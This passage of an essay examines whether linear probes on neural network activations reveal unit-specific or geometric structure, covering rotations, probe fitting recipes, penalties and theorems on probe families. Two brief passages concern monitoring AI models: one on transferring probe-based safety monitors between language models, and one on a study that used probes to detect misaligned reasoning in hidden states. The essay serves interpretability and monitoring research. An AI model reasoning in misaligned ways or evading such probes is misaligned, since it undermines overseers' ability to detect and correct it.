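# Whether linear probes reveal coordinate-specific or geometric structure in neural representations

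## Linear probes, coordinates and geometry

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regressor trained on a neural network's internal activity to predict some property of the network's input, such as the part of speech of a word, the truth of a sentence, or the position of an object in a camera image. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, the activity carries information about the property. The probe's score does not show whether that information belongs to one or a few of the network's units or to the arrangement of the activity as a whole. In the second case, the units are just one of many sets of axes for describing the activity.

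Each layer of a neural network consists of units, or neurons, and each unit produces one number for a given input. The layer's d numbers, in a fixed order, form its activation vector h, a point in a space with d axes, one per unit. This coordinate system is the layer's native basis. The layer's representation of a set of inputs is a cloud of points, one per input.

Much of the probing literature on transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, concerns a set of activations called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a running sum. It starts as the vector for a token (a word or piece of a word), and each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as its input and adds its output back to the stream. The stream has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands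 in large ones. Here "unit" also refers to these coordinates.

### Training and testing a probe

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed the probe as a general tool. They compared it to a thermometer because it measures the network without changing it, though the probe has trainable parameters of its own.

Suppose the property is truth. The researcher runs a language model on a set of true and false statements, records the activation vector at one layer for each, and labels it 1 or 0. Part of the data goes aside for testing. On the rest, an optimiser looks for weights w and a bias b such that the score

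w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

comes out high for true statements and low for false ones. With yes-or-no labels, a logistic function turns the score into a probability, and the fit minimises the gap between probabilities and labels; with more classes, each class has its own weights. Alain and Bengio noted that this fitting problem is convex, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. If the property is a quantity, ordinary least squares does the job. Then w and b stay put while the researcher scores the held-out statements. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a study of this kind by Bürger and colleagues, whose classifier, after some preprocessing and projection, reached 94% accuracy on test statements from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small open language model.

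The split between training and test data needs care. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) used probes on robot-control models to predict the 3D positions of an object and of the robot's wrist, and split the data by whole episodes rather than single frames. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a frame-by-frame split would let a probe score well on near-copies of its training data.

A held-out score also needs a baseline, and chance is often too easy to beat. On a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that layers with random, untrained weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%, so a good score need not reflect anything the network learned.

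Another check is to shuffle the labels at random, leave the activations unchanged, and fit and test a new probe in the same way. If the new probe beats the baseline, the most likely cause is a leak in the procedure. *Refit the Probe* (2026) ran this check on networks that track a running state. On its parity task, the probes with shuffled labels averaged between 0.498 and 0.502, against a baseline of 0.5, while the probes with real labels scored 0.9997 or higher.

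*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) used random labels differently, to measure how much a probe can memorise. Each word got a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% on real part-of-speech labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The more flexible probe was only 0.1 points better on the real task but much better at memorising, which is a large part of the argument for keeping probes linear. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the control rewards pure memorising and doesn't resemble a language task, because a word's random label never varies, whereas "love" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another.

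One way to avoid this problem is to randomise less. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled labels only among states at the same position in a chain of reasoning. The control probe could still use position, so any advantage of the real probe had to come from something else. All 50 real probes outperformed their controls at the layers the paper focused on.

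Even when a probe passes such checks, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses that its success is correlational. The property can be decoded, but the network may not use it. A probe can also fail because of the choice of labels. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites probes on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. The probes reached only 62–75% accuracy when the labels were "black" and "white", but 99% when they were "mine" and "yours".

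None of these controls bears on whether the units are special. For that, one has to change the axes.

### Rotations, stretches and three kinds of probe

For example, a layer with two units might map four inputs to the corners of a rectangle 2 wide and 6 high, centred on the origin. Only inputs A and B, the two right-hand corners, have the property. Among these inputs, the property depends only on the horizontal coordinate, so a probe with weights (1, 0) and no bias scores A and B at +1 and the other two inputs, C and D, at −1.

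Now turn the whole rectangle by 45 degrees about the origin. Every coordinate changes, while every distance and angle between points stays the same. That is a rotation: multiplication of each activation vector by an orthogonal matrix Q, one for which QᵀQ is the identity. (Strictly, this definition also admits mirror reflections.)

| Input | Has the property | Original activations | After rotation | Old weights (1, 0) | New weights (0.71, 0.71) |
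|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | (1, 3) | (−1.41, 2.83) | −1.41 | +1 |
| B | yes | (1, −3) | (2.83, −1.41) | +2.83 | +1 |
| C | no | (−1, 3) | (−2.83, 1.41) | −2.83 | −1 |
| D | no | (−1, −3) | (1.41, −2.83) | +1.41 | −1 |

An invertible linear map multiplies each vector by a matrix that has an inverse, so it can stretch and shear as well as rotate. Tripling the horizontal coordinate turns the original rectangle into a square. This changes the geometry, because input A was much closer to C than to B and is now equally far from both, but dividing the coordinate by three restores the original vectors. Setting the horizontal coordinate to zero would not be invertible, and the property could not be recovered.

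A fixed probe is trained once and then applied unchanged to transformed or later activations. In the table's old-weights column, the fixed probe puts two of the four inputs on the right side of zero, no better than guessing. A refitted probe is trained again on the new activations and their labels. It can find weights such as (0.71, 0.71) and classify all four inputs correctly, because a rotation preserves all the information a linear probe can use.

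A realigned probe gets those weights without new labels for the property, by transforming the old weights according to the known or estimated change of coordinates. For a map h′ = Ah, Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, give the new weights as w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw, which reduces to Qw for a rotation Q. In the stretched example, the horizontal coordinate triples and its weight falls to a third. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, describe the same idea more generally as undoing the change of coordinates and then applying the old probe, so that every input keeps its old score. This is exact if the map is known, but if the map is estimated from data, the result is only as good as the estimate.

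The literature uses "frozen" and "retrained" loosely. "Frozen" often means a fixed probe, but it also describes a network whose weights don't change while someone probes it, and "retrained" usually means refitted. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (Chandrasekhar and Melnyk, 2026) also holds its probes fixed through training, but they are random directions, not fitted to any property. Its distinction between recoverability and accessibility still applies to fitted probes. A freshly fitted probe measures recoverability, which is whether the property is available to an observer who adapts, while a fixed probe measures only whether the property is accessible along one particular direction.

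### Three claims about where a property sits

People who say that a network "represents" a property may be claiming any of three things.

One claim is that particular units encode the property. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example of curve detectors, single units that respond to curves in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1. This claim depends on the axes. In the two-unit picture, the first unit alone classifies all four inputs correctly before the rotation, but afterwards no threshold on either unit classifies more than three correctly. The accuracy of the best single unit is therefore an axis-sensitive readout, a measure whose value can change when the axes are rotated.

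A weaker claim is that the property has a direction, which need not be an axis. In word embeddings (the vectors that language models assign to words), the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", and this shared step is a gender direction. Many of its coordinates in the native basis may be well away from zero. Elhage and colleagues helped to popularise a general version of this claim, the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space, so an activation vector is a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. The strong form of the hypothesis covers every feature a network uses, while the weak form covers only some of them.

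An axis is a direction, so the claim about units implies the claim about directions, but not the reverse. After a rotation, the gender direction still exists but has different coordinates.

The remaining claim is about relations among activations that survive a change of axes. Lee, Canby and colleagues list studies of two language models, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, in which the days of the week lie on a circle. Tuesday's place is defined by its position between Monday and Wednesday, and no single direction captures the cycle. Rotating the axes leaves the circle intact, while stretching them unequally turns it into an ellipse, which keeps the days in order but no longer evenly spaced. The claim therefore needs to specify which changes of axes it covers. Yao and colleagues arrange these changes in a hierarchy. Rotations and shifts preserve both distances and angles, uniform rescaling preserves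 only angles, and general invertible changes of axes preserve neither, though they still keep straight lines straight and subspaces the same dimension.

A refitted probe can succeed in all of these cases, so writers tend to report its success as whichever claim they had in mind, even though the claims can differ greatly. When the seven days of the week lie on a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the other six, so seven separate probes, one per day, could each score perfectly without anyone noticing the circle. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes the related point that a classifier can separate the values of a concept even when no consistent direction leads from one value to another across different inputs.

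### Studying single units and reusing probes

The value of studying single units depends on whether the native basis is privileged, meaning that its axes differ systematically from random directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues give a thought experiment in which it isn't. If every word embedding is multiplied by a random invertible matrix and the inverse is built into the weights that follow, the model computes exactly what it did before, but with entirely different numbers on each unit. An account of what unit 17 responds to would then depend on an arbitrary choice of basis. An activation function that acts on each unit separately rules out such arbitrary changes of basis and can make the axes special. The residual stream has no such function, and the 2021 paper concluded that one could rotate it, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour.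 However, *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reported that its axes are not arbitrary in trained models.

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, who place language models somewhere between the extremes, spell out the stakes. If the coordinates are arbitrary, work on single neurons finds nothing that a random direction would not. If they are privileged, methods that ignore rotation miss real structure. It's tempting to settle the matter by noting that most units in language models respond to several unrelated things. They argue, I think rightly, that this doesn't follow, because such a unit may still carry more about a given feature than a random mixture of all the units would. The way to find out is a rotation control, which repeats the same measurement on randomly rotated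 activations.

Coordinates also matter in practice when a probe is reused, because its weights refer to the units of one network at one moment in its training. Alain and Bengio remark that neurons may have entirely different roles in two separately trained copies of the same architecture. A probe trained on one copy would then apply its weights to the wrong units in the other. If the two copies share their geometry, a realigned probe can still work. Lee and Kondor report moving safety monitors from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B, language models from different developers, without labels for the monitored property in Mistral-7B.

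The same problem is milder across checkpoints of a single network, because their coordinates share a history. If a probe fitted on an earlier checkpoint fails on a later one, the network may have lost the property or may now represent it along a different direction. Refitting the probe can distinguish these cases but requires new labels. If the direction has changed, a researcher who only refits will see steady accuracy and may not notice the change.

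## What a rotation does to fixed and refitted probes

The rectangle in the previous section had only two units and four inputs, but two lines of algebra show why any representation behaves the same way under rotation.

Take a probe with weights w and bias b, and replace every activation vector h with Qh. The fixed probe now computes

w·(Qh) + b = (Qᵀw)·h + b.

Moving a matrix from one side of a dot product to the other transposes it, so applying the old weights w to the new activations gives exactly the same scores as applying Qᵀw to the old activations. The fixed probe therefore measures a different direction of the original representation. In the rectangle example, that direction was (0.71, −0.71), which mixes the coordinate that carried the property with the one that didn't.

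A refit can use any weights at all, including Qw, the weights of the realigned probe, and with those

(Qw)·(Qh) + b = w·(QᵀQh) + b = w·h + b,

since QᵀQ is the identity. Every input gets its original score back. The same substitution works for any other weights, so each linear probe on the original activations has a twin on the rotated ones with identical scores, and vice versa. No rotation can raise or lower the best accuracy that a linear probe can reach. Whether a particular fitting procedure arrives at the twin of its earlier answer is a separate matter and depends on the procedure.

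### A worked example with 4,096 units

Suppose a layer has 4,096 units, the width of Llama-3-8B, and half of the inputs have some property. Activation vectors for those inputs have mean 2u, where u is a vector of length 1, and vectors for the other inputs have mean −2u. Both classes have Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 in every direction.

The best probe here is w = u with no bias. Its score is +2 or −2 plus noise, so it misclassifies an example only when the noise has the opposite sign and is larger than 2 in magnitude. Its accuracy is Φ(2) = 97.7%, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

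Now apply a rotation that turns u by an angle t. Measured along the old weights, the class centres move in from ±2 to ±2 cos t. The noise along the old weights still has standard deviation 1, because a round cloud stays round. The fixed probe's accuracy is therefore

Φ(2 cos t),

which is 97.7% at 0 degrees, 84.1% at 60 and 50% at 90. Beyond 90 degrees the probe gets most answers backwards, and at 180 it is right only 2.3% of the time.

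A random rotation in a space this large almost always turns u by close to 90 degrees. In d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a given direction and a random one averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. Here that is 1/64, or less than one degree from perpendicular. The fixed probe typically scores about 51%, or 49% if the cosine is negative. The refitted probe stays at 97.7% whatever the angle, provided there are enough labels to find the best weights.

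The same thing happens in simulations. In *Finite-Horizon Fisher Memory in Two-Sided Power-Bounded Recurrent Systems*, Lee (2026) studied linear networks that store a noisy signal. Accuracy on a two-way decision followed a formula of the same form, Φ(a√J), with a mean error below 0.002. Here a is the size of the signal and J is its Fisher information, a measure of how precisely the stored state determines the signal. After storage, a known invertible map kept changing the state. The accuracy of a decoder fixed at the training horizon fell to chance although J had not changed, and realigning the decoder restored its decisions to numerical precision.

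Chance-level accuracy from a fixed probe is thus poor evidence that information has been lost, even when nobody has rotated the activations. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), frozen linear probes on random networks scored 20.6–28.9% on fresh text with numbered sentences, and 11.1–12.2% on the same text without the numbers. Removing the numbers also shortened the input and shifted every token's position. The paper rightly does not conclude that the activations contained no recoverable information.

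### Two opposite codes with the same result

In the example, u can point in any direction. At one extreme, the signal sits on one unit, with u = (1, 0, …, 0). That unit averages +2 for inputs with the property and −2 for the rest, while the other 4,095 units carry only noise. At the other extreme, the signal is spread evenly across all units, with every coordinate of u equal to 1/64. Each unit's average then shifts by only about 0.03 in either direction, against noise of 1, so a probe can read the property only by adding up thousands of units.

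Under a random rotation, the fixed probe's accuracy falls from 97.7% to about 51% for both codes, while the refitted probe's accuracy stays at 97.7%. The results are the same even though the codes are about as different as two linear codes can be, because the derivation uses only the length of u and the angle t, not u's individual coordinates.

Researchers therefore cannot tell which kind of code a model has from the fact that the fixed probe failed and the refitted probe recovered. Both can happen whether the signal is on one unit or on all of them, so neither result shows whether the probe relied on particular units or whether the property is encoded in the geometry. A researcher would get the same contrast from an untrained network with a decodable property, or from random numbers drawn as in the example. The size of the drop also depends on the researcher's choice of Q, since a small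 rotation barely affects the fixed probe's performance under either code.

This argument assumes that the researcher draws Q without regard to the axes. Shuffling the units is also an orthogonal transformation, but it separates the two codes in the example. The fixed probe keeps its 97.7% on the even signal, because all its weights are equal, but drops to 50% on the one-unit signal unless the shuffle leaves that unit in place. The fixed probe would also fail after a shuffle if the even signal's weights had random signs, so the shuffle detects equal weights rather than a code that uses few units.

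Real activations rarely centre on the origin. If their mean is μ, a rotation moves the fixed probe's average score from w·μ + b to (Qᵀw)·μ + b. When that shift is large compared with the spread of the scores, the probe puts every input into one class. Its accuracy is then 50% if the classes are equal in size, but if nine inputs in ten lack the property, it could be 90% or 10%, depending on which class that is. A fixed probe with 90% accuracy after a rotation may therefore be putting every input into the same class.

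The contrast has one modest use, as a check on code. If the fitting method is rotation-invariant but the refitted probe's accuracy changes after a rotation, then there is a bug, the solver stopped early, or some step in the pipeline treats the units separately.

### The best single unit

Telling the two codes apart requires a readout that depends on the axes. The simplest is the accuracy of the best single unit. When the signal is on one unit, that unit alone classifies 97.7% of inputs correctly. A random rotation spreads the signal unevenly over all 4,096 coordinates. The largest share is then about 0.059, so the best unit's accuracy falls to Φ(2 × 0.059), or about 55%.

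When the signal is spread evenly, the best unit is again at about 55% after the rotation, up from the 51.2% at which every unit starts, because a random direction has some coordinates larger than the average. Both figures are close to chance.

| Readout | Signal on one unit, before rotation | Signal on one unit, after | Signal on all units, before rotation | Signal on all units, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
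| Fixed probe | 97.7% | about 51% | 97.7% | about 51% |
| Refitted probe | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Best single unit | 97.7% | about 55% | 51.2% | about 55% |

The best unit should therefore be compared with a baseline of 55% rather than 50%, which the rotation control provides automatically. With limited data, the baseline rises further if the researcher picks and scores the unit on the same examples. On 1,000 balanced examples of pure noise, the best of 4,096 units would score about 56% by chance. de Varda and colleagues, who apply this kind of readout to language models, avoid this inflation by matching units on one part of the data and scoring them on another.

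A null result from the best single unit doesn't show that the axes are arbitrary, because many units may share the signal. If 4 units share it equally, the best one reaches 84.1%, and if 16 share it, 69.1%. With about 290 units, the best one reaches only 55%, the same as when the signal lies along a random direction. Yet 290 units are only 7% of the layer, and such a code would clearly favour some axes over others. A probe restricted to the best 290 units would detect this preference, scoring 97.7% before the rotation and only about 88% after it, because the 290 largest coordinates of a random direction hold about a third of the signal's squared length.

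### Recipes that ignore a rotation and recipes that don't

Algebraically, a refitted probe can always recover the original scores. It does so exactly only if the fitting procedure picks Qw on the rotated data whenever it picks w on the original data. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, calls a learning algorithm rotationally invariant if rotating both the training inputs and the test input leaves its predictions unchanged.

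In Ng's proof for logistic regression with an L2 penalty, the fitted weights maximise the log-probability of the training labels minus α times the sum of squared weights, where α sets the strength of the penalty. On data rotated by Q, the weights Qw give the same scores as w gave on the original data, and hence the same log-probability. The penalty is also the same, because the sum of squared weights is the squared length of the vector, which a rotation preserves. Every w therefore has a counterpart Qw with the same total, so if w maximises the total on the original data, Qw maximises it on the rotated data. When α is above zero, only one set of weights reaches the maximum, so refitting on the rotated data must give Qw.

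The same reasoning covers ridge regression, which is least squares with an L2 penalty. It also covers plain least squares if the solution is unique. With more units than training examples, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, and rotation leaves the refitted probe's predictions unchanged only if the solver chooses among them by a rule that doesn't depend on the rotation, such as taking the shortest vector. A difference-of-means probe's weights are the average activation with the property minus the average without it. Rotation multiplies both averages by Q, so it multiplies the weights by Q too.

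*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) describes the limitation of such a recipe. For a given training set, its predictions depend on a test input only through that input's dot products with the training inputs, and rotating the axes doesn't change those dot products.

| Recipe | Indifferent to rotation? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Yes | Both means rotate with the data |
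| Least squares | Yes, with a unique or shortest solution | The errors depend only on the scores |
| Ridge regression | Yes | The penalty depends only on the length of w |
| Logistic regression with an L2 penalty | Yes | The penalty depends only on the length of w |
| Any fit with an L1 penalty | No | The sum of absolute weights depends on the axes |
| Per-unit standardisation before a penalised fit | No | Each unit's scale depends on the axes |
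| Choosing k units | No | The candidates are the axes themselves |
| Decision tree | No | Each split compares one unit with a threshold |
| Adam, stopped early | No | Each weight has its own step size |

An L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. In the worked example, a probe on one unit with weight 1 has a penalty of 1. After a random rotation, the probe that gives the same scores has a penalty of about 51, although the length of its weight vector hasn't changed. As *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) notes, reordering the units doesn't change the L1 penalty. Flipping their signs doesn't change it either. Decision trees and the selection of k units are sensitive to rotation for a more obvious reason: they work on one coordinate at a time. In the two-unit rectangle, a tree needs one split before the 45-degree rotation and two after it.

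Per-unit standardisation, a routine first step in many probing pipelines, is easier to overlook. It subtracts each unit's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Those standard deviations depend on the choice of axes, so standardising makes a fit depend on the axes even if rotation would otherwise not affect it. *Ulterior Motives* (2026), which used probes to look for misaligned reasoning in the hidden states of a GPT-2-sized model, standardised all 768 units before fitting a logistic regression with an L2 penalty. This made the fit depend on the axes, although the stated aim was for accuracy to reflect "latent geometry rather than scale differences between dimensions".

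For example, suppose that two uncorrelated units have standard deviations of 1 and 10, and that the property depends only on the quieter one. Standardisation gives both a standard deviation of 1. Rotating the activations by 45 degrees first gives both units a standard deviation of about 7.1. Dividing both by 7.1 leaves the cloud of activations ten times as long as it is wide, and shrinks the direction that carries the property by a factor of 7.1. To reproduce the probe's old outputs, the weights must be 7.1 times as long, which makes the L2 penalty on them about 50 times as large. This may hardly matter with plenty of data and a weak penalty, but a change in the refitted probe's score after rotation could come from the preprocessing. Dividing every unit by the same number avoids the problem.

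The optimiser can also make a refitted probe depend on the axes. Ordinary gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, which rotates with the data. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, prove that if training starts from zero and takes infinitely small steps, the weights rotate with the data at every point in training. But Adam, probably the most common optimiser in deep learning, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's own gradients. Mohammadigohari and Camps-Valls (2026), in *Optimization Geometry of Equivalent Brownian RKHS Representations*, prove that the only orthogonal changes of coordinates that always preserve the form of the standard Adam update are reorderings and sign flips.

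In the worked example, each probe starts from zero weights and takes a single step using 1,000 labelled examples. Gradient descent reaches about 92% accuracy under both codes, before and after any rotation. Adam's first step changes every weight by almost the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. When the signal is on one unit, the useful weight moves no further than the 4,095 useless ones, so the probe scores about 51%. Equal steps are well suited to a signal spread evenly across the units, and there the probe scores about 91%. After a random rotation, both codes give about 87%, so someone who stopped training after this step would find that rotation had improved the probe for the one-unit code.

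Training for one step is an extreme case of early stopping. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues, 2024) points out that different optimisers on the same loss reach the same minimum by different paths, at least in the linear problems it analyses, which have more examples than dimensions. It reports that Adam and the related optimiser AdaGrad curve away from solutions that use few coordinates, and that they fit the noise before the signal, in line with the calculation above. If Adam trains a probe all the way to a unique minimum, rotation can affect the result only through the loss and penalty.

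Lee and Kondor consider sensitivity to the axes a defect in a probe. They argue that if a change of coordinates takes some probes outside their family, a property can look accessible in one coordinate system and inaccessible in another, though the information is the same. They found that sparse quadratic probes, which use only a few products of coordinates, failed after a change of coordinates, while full quadratic probes still worked to machine precision. I think they are right if the goal is to make claims that hold in any coordinates, but testing whether the units are special requires a probe that is sensitive to the axes.

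### Ng's argument about irrelevant features

Ng mainly studied how many training examples a learner needs when most of its input features are irrelevant. He proved that for logistic regression with an L1 penalty, this number grows only logarithmically with d, the number of features, if a few of them are enough to predict the label. For any rotationally invariant learner, it grows at least linearly with d in the worst case, even when a single feature determines the label.

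The proof of the lower bound starts from a standard result in learning theory. For linear classifiers in d dimensions, some problem (a distribution of inputs and a separating direction) requires a number of examples proportional to d/ε to reach an error rate of ε. Rotating this problem can align its separating direction with the first axis, so that the label depends only on whether the first feature exceeds a threshold. A method that selects features could then solve it with on the order of log d examples. But a rotationally invariant learner makes the same predictions on the rotated problem as on the original, so it still needs on the order of d/ε examples.

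This worst-case result guarantees only that such a problem exists, and real activations may be much easier to learn from. But Ng's experiments suggest that the difficulty also arises with less contrived distributions. With Gaussian inputs, 100 training examples and one relevant feature, the L1 fit kept a very low error even with 1,000 features, while the error of the L2 fit rose quickly towards 50%.

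Collecting more examples than features does not remove the gap if the labels are noisy, as Warmuth and colleagues showed. Without noise, the lower bounds become uninformative once there are as many examples as features. Ghosh and colleagues extended the noisy-label result to logistic regression with yes-or-no labels, the usual setting for a probe. With n examples and d features, s of them relevant, the excess loss of a rotation-invariant method is at least of order (d − 1)/n, compared with s log d/n for a method that favours sparse weights. For one relevant unit out of 4,096, the ratio is roughly 500, ignoring constants.

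These theorems assume that the inputs have no preferred direction. Real data never quite meet that assumption, so Warmuth and colleagues also ran a test on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing. They doubled the number of input features by adding pixels of pure noise. The accuracy of an ordinary fully connected network fell from 85% to 71%. Accuracy stayed at 85% in a version where each input weight was the product of two trainable numbers, which makes gradient descent favour sparse weights.

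This suggests that the number of labels an L1 probe needs could serve as a second axis-sensitive readout. If the signal sits on a few units, an L1 probe trained on a few hundred examples should do well on the native activations and clearly worse on rotated ones. If the signal is as spread out as a random direction, the probe should do equally well on both. An L2 probe without per-unit standardisation gives the same learning curve in both bases, however the signal is encoded. The comparison has to use few enough labels for the two L1 curves to separate, because with unlimited data and a vanishing penalty both reach the same accuracy. The researcher also has to tune the penalty separately in each basis. In the worked example, the L1 norm of the weights that produce the same scores rose from 1 to about 51, so a penalty strength that suits the native activations could remove most of the signal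 after the rotation and exaggerate the difference.

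## Which geometry a linear probe can detect

Rotations are not the only maps that leave the best accuracy of a linear probe unchanged. Suppose the new activations are h′ = Ah + t, where A is any invertible matrix and t is a fixed shift. With the realigned weights introduced earlier, w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw, and a new bias b′ = b − w′·t, the score is

w′·h′ + b′ = w·(A⁻¹Ah) + w′·t + b − w′·t = w·h + b,

so every input keeps its old score. The matrix A may stretch one direction a thousandfold, squash another and shear the whole cloud of points. A probe fitted without a penalty, on enough labels to pin down the best weights, will be exactly as accurate as before, although almost every distance and angle has changed. Its accuracy therefore carries no information about distances or angles.

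The probing literature uses "geometric" in two senses. In the strict sense, it describes properties that rotations preserve, including all distances and angles. In the looser sense, it describes properties that all invertible linear maps preserve, such as whether a flat boundary can separate two groups of inputs, or how many dimensions a group spans. An unpenalised probe's success is evidence only about the looser kind. For example, seven perfect probes for the days of the week cannot show whether the days are evenly spaced around their circle.

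A stretch or shear does affect some linear probes, such as the difference-of-means probe. In the earlier example, A and B are at (1, 3) and (1, −3), and C and D are at (−1, 3) and (−1, −3). Adding each point's horizontal coordinate to its vertical one shears this rectangle. The horizontal coordinate still separates the classes, and least squares still finds the weights (1, 0). But the class means are now (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the difference-of-means weights are (2, 2). These weights give B a score of −2 and C a score of +2, so the probe misclassifies two of the four inputs.

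This is because a step between two activations transforms differently from a set of probe weights, even though both are lists of d numbers. Yao and colleagues point out that when A is applied to the activations, a step v becomes Av, while a set of weights w becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀw. The two rules are the same for a rotation, which is why the difference-of-means recipe passed the rotation test.

### How a penalty brings scale back

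Most researchers fit their probes with a penalty on large weights, and this makes the result depend on scale. Consider a single unit whose activation is h = sy, where y is the quantity to predict, with mean 0 and variance 1. There is no noise, and s sets the scale. Ridge regression picks the weight w that minimises

average of (y − wh)² + λw²,

where λ is the penalty per example. The minimum is at w = s/(s² + λ), the one-unit case of the general solution given by Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. The prediction is then cy, with c = s²/(s² + λ), and the share of the variance it explains is R² = 1 − (1 − c)².

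| Scale s | Variance of h | c, with λ = 0.01 | R², with λ = 0.01 | R², no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.02 | 1 |

All three rows contain the same information about y. In the last row, a perfect prediction needs a weight of 100, which would add a penalty of 0.01 × 100² = 100, while predicting zero for every input gives a total loss of only 1. The fitted weight is therefore tiny.

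R² is low here because the predictions are too small. They still correlate perfectly with y, so a classifier that uses only their sign would lose no accuracy. With more than one unit, the penalty can also change the classifier's decisions. For example, a second unit might have variance 1 and correlate with y at 0.8, with all variables Gaussian. At s = 1, the ridge probe relies almost entirely on the first unit and gets the sign of y right for 99.6% of inputs. At s = 0.01, it relies on the second unit instead, and accuracy drops to about 80%.

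A penalised score therefore gives information about geometry in the strict sense, but only relative to λ. Yao and colleagues note that an L2 penalty leaves a probe equivariant only under maps that preserve distances. Even multiplying all activations by the same number changes the result unless the researcher changes λ to match. In this noise-free example, a researcher who tuned λ on held-out data would choose a value near zero and recover the lost R². Refitting the one-unit probe over a range of penalties can also measure the variance of the signal, which equals the value of λ at which R² falls to 0.75.

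### Lee and Kondor's theorems

Whether a stretch is just a change of coordinates depends on when two networks count as having the same representation. Lee and Kondor start from behaviour, imagining two language models whose scores for every possible next token match on every input in some set. The models may have different architectures and weights, but each ends in a readout, a matrix that turns the final hidden vector into one score per token.

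They assume that the hidden vectors have the same length d in both models, that the first model's hidden vectors span all d dimensions, and that both readouts have full rank, so every direction in the hidden space affects some score. Under these conditions, exactly one invertible matrix maps one model's final hidden vectors onto the other's.

The proof is short. Pick d tokens whose rows in the first readout are linearly independent, and stack them into a square matrix L. The rows for the same tokens in the second readout form a matrix L*. These rows must be independent too, because if some combination of them were zero, the matching combination of scores would be zero on every input. The same combination of the first model's rows would then be zero, since its hidden vectors span the space. Equal scores mean that L*h* = Lh for every input, where h and h* are the two hidden vectors, and so

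h* = (L*)⁻¹L h,

with the same matrix for all inputs. If the readouts have biases, the argument also allows a shift, which makes the relation affine. If the models agree only on probabilities, the proof works with differences between scores, under slightly stronger assumptions.

No two separately trained models agree exactly, so Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version. If the root-mean-square distance between the two models' score vectors is at most ε, then some linear map brings their hidden vectors to within ε/σ of each other. σ is the smallest singular value of the second readout, which measures how strongly the readout responds to the direction that affects it least. If σ = 0.01, the hidden vectors could still differ after this mapping by up to 100 times as much as the scores.

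The proof covers only the final layer, but researchers often probe the middle ones. Two models can reach the same scores through different intermediate steps, so the proof does not imply that their middle layers match. Lee and Kondor say that the symmetries in those layers may be weaker, richer or only approximate, and they leave the extension to future work. The theorem also does not establish how much the final layers of trained models differ. It allows any invertible map between them, including extreme stretches, but training may rarely produce these.

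If affine maps are just changes of coordinates, then after any such map, a family of probes should still contain one that gives each input the same score as before. Lee and Kondor also require the probes to be simple, meaning that every probe in the family is a weighted sum of a fixed, finite list of continuous functions. Their other main theorem proves that, apart from the trivial family containing only zero, the only families that meet both conditions are the polynomials up to some degree. Degree 0 gives constants, degree 1 gives linear probes with a bias, and degree 2 adds the squares and products of coordinates.

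Most other functions fail because stretching the axis produces too many new functions. A stable family that contained sin(x) would also have to contain sin(2x), sin(3x) and so on, and no finite list can generate them all. Polynomials avoid this problem because stretching the axis only multiplies x² by a constant. The simplicity condition matters as much as stability. A probe with one trainable hidden layer is also stable under affine maps, since its first layer can compensate for the change of coordinates. It falls outside the theorem only because its possible functions don't form a finite-dimensional linear space.

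Linear probes are thus the simplest useful members of a larger series, and they cannot detect some structure that survives every invertible linear map. In one of Lee and Kondor's tests, 64-dimensional activations encoded two values, each +1 or −1, and the probes had to predict whether the values were equal. Linear probes were 50.1% accurate, which is chance level, and quadratic probes were 100% accurate.

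They found a milder version of this in Pythia, a family of open language models. The task was to tell whether a subject and a verb agreed in number, using the scores of 30 linear probes on each word. A linear classifier on these scores reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.76, depending on model size. (AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one.) Adding a single product of two weighted sums raised the AUROC to between 0.90 and 0.96. A failed linear probe therefore doesn't show that a property has no stable place in the geometry, even in the looser sense.

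### Angles between probe directions

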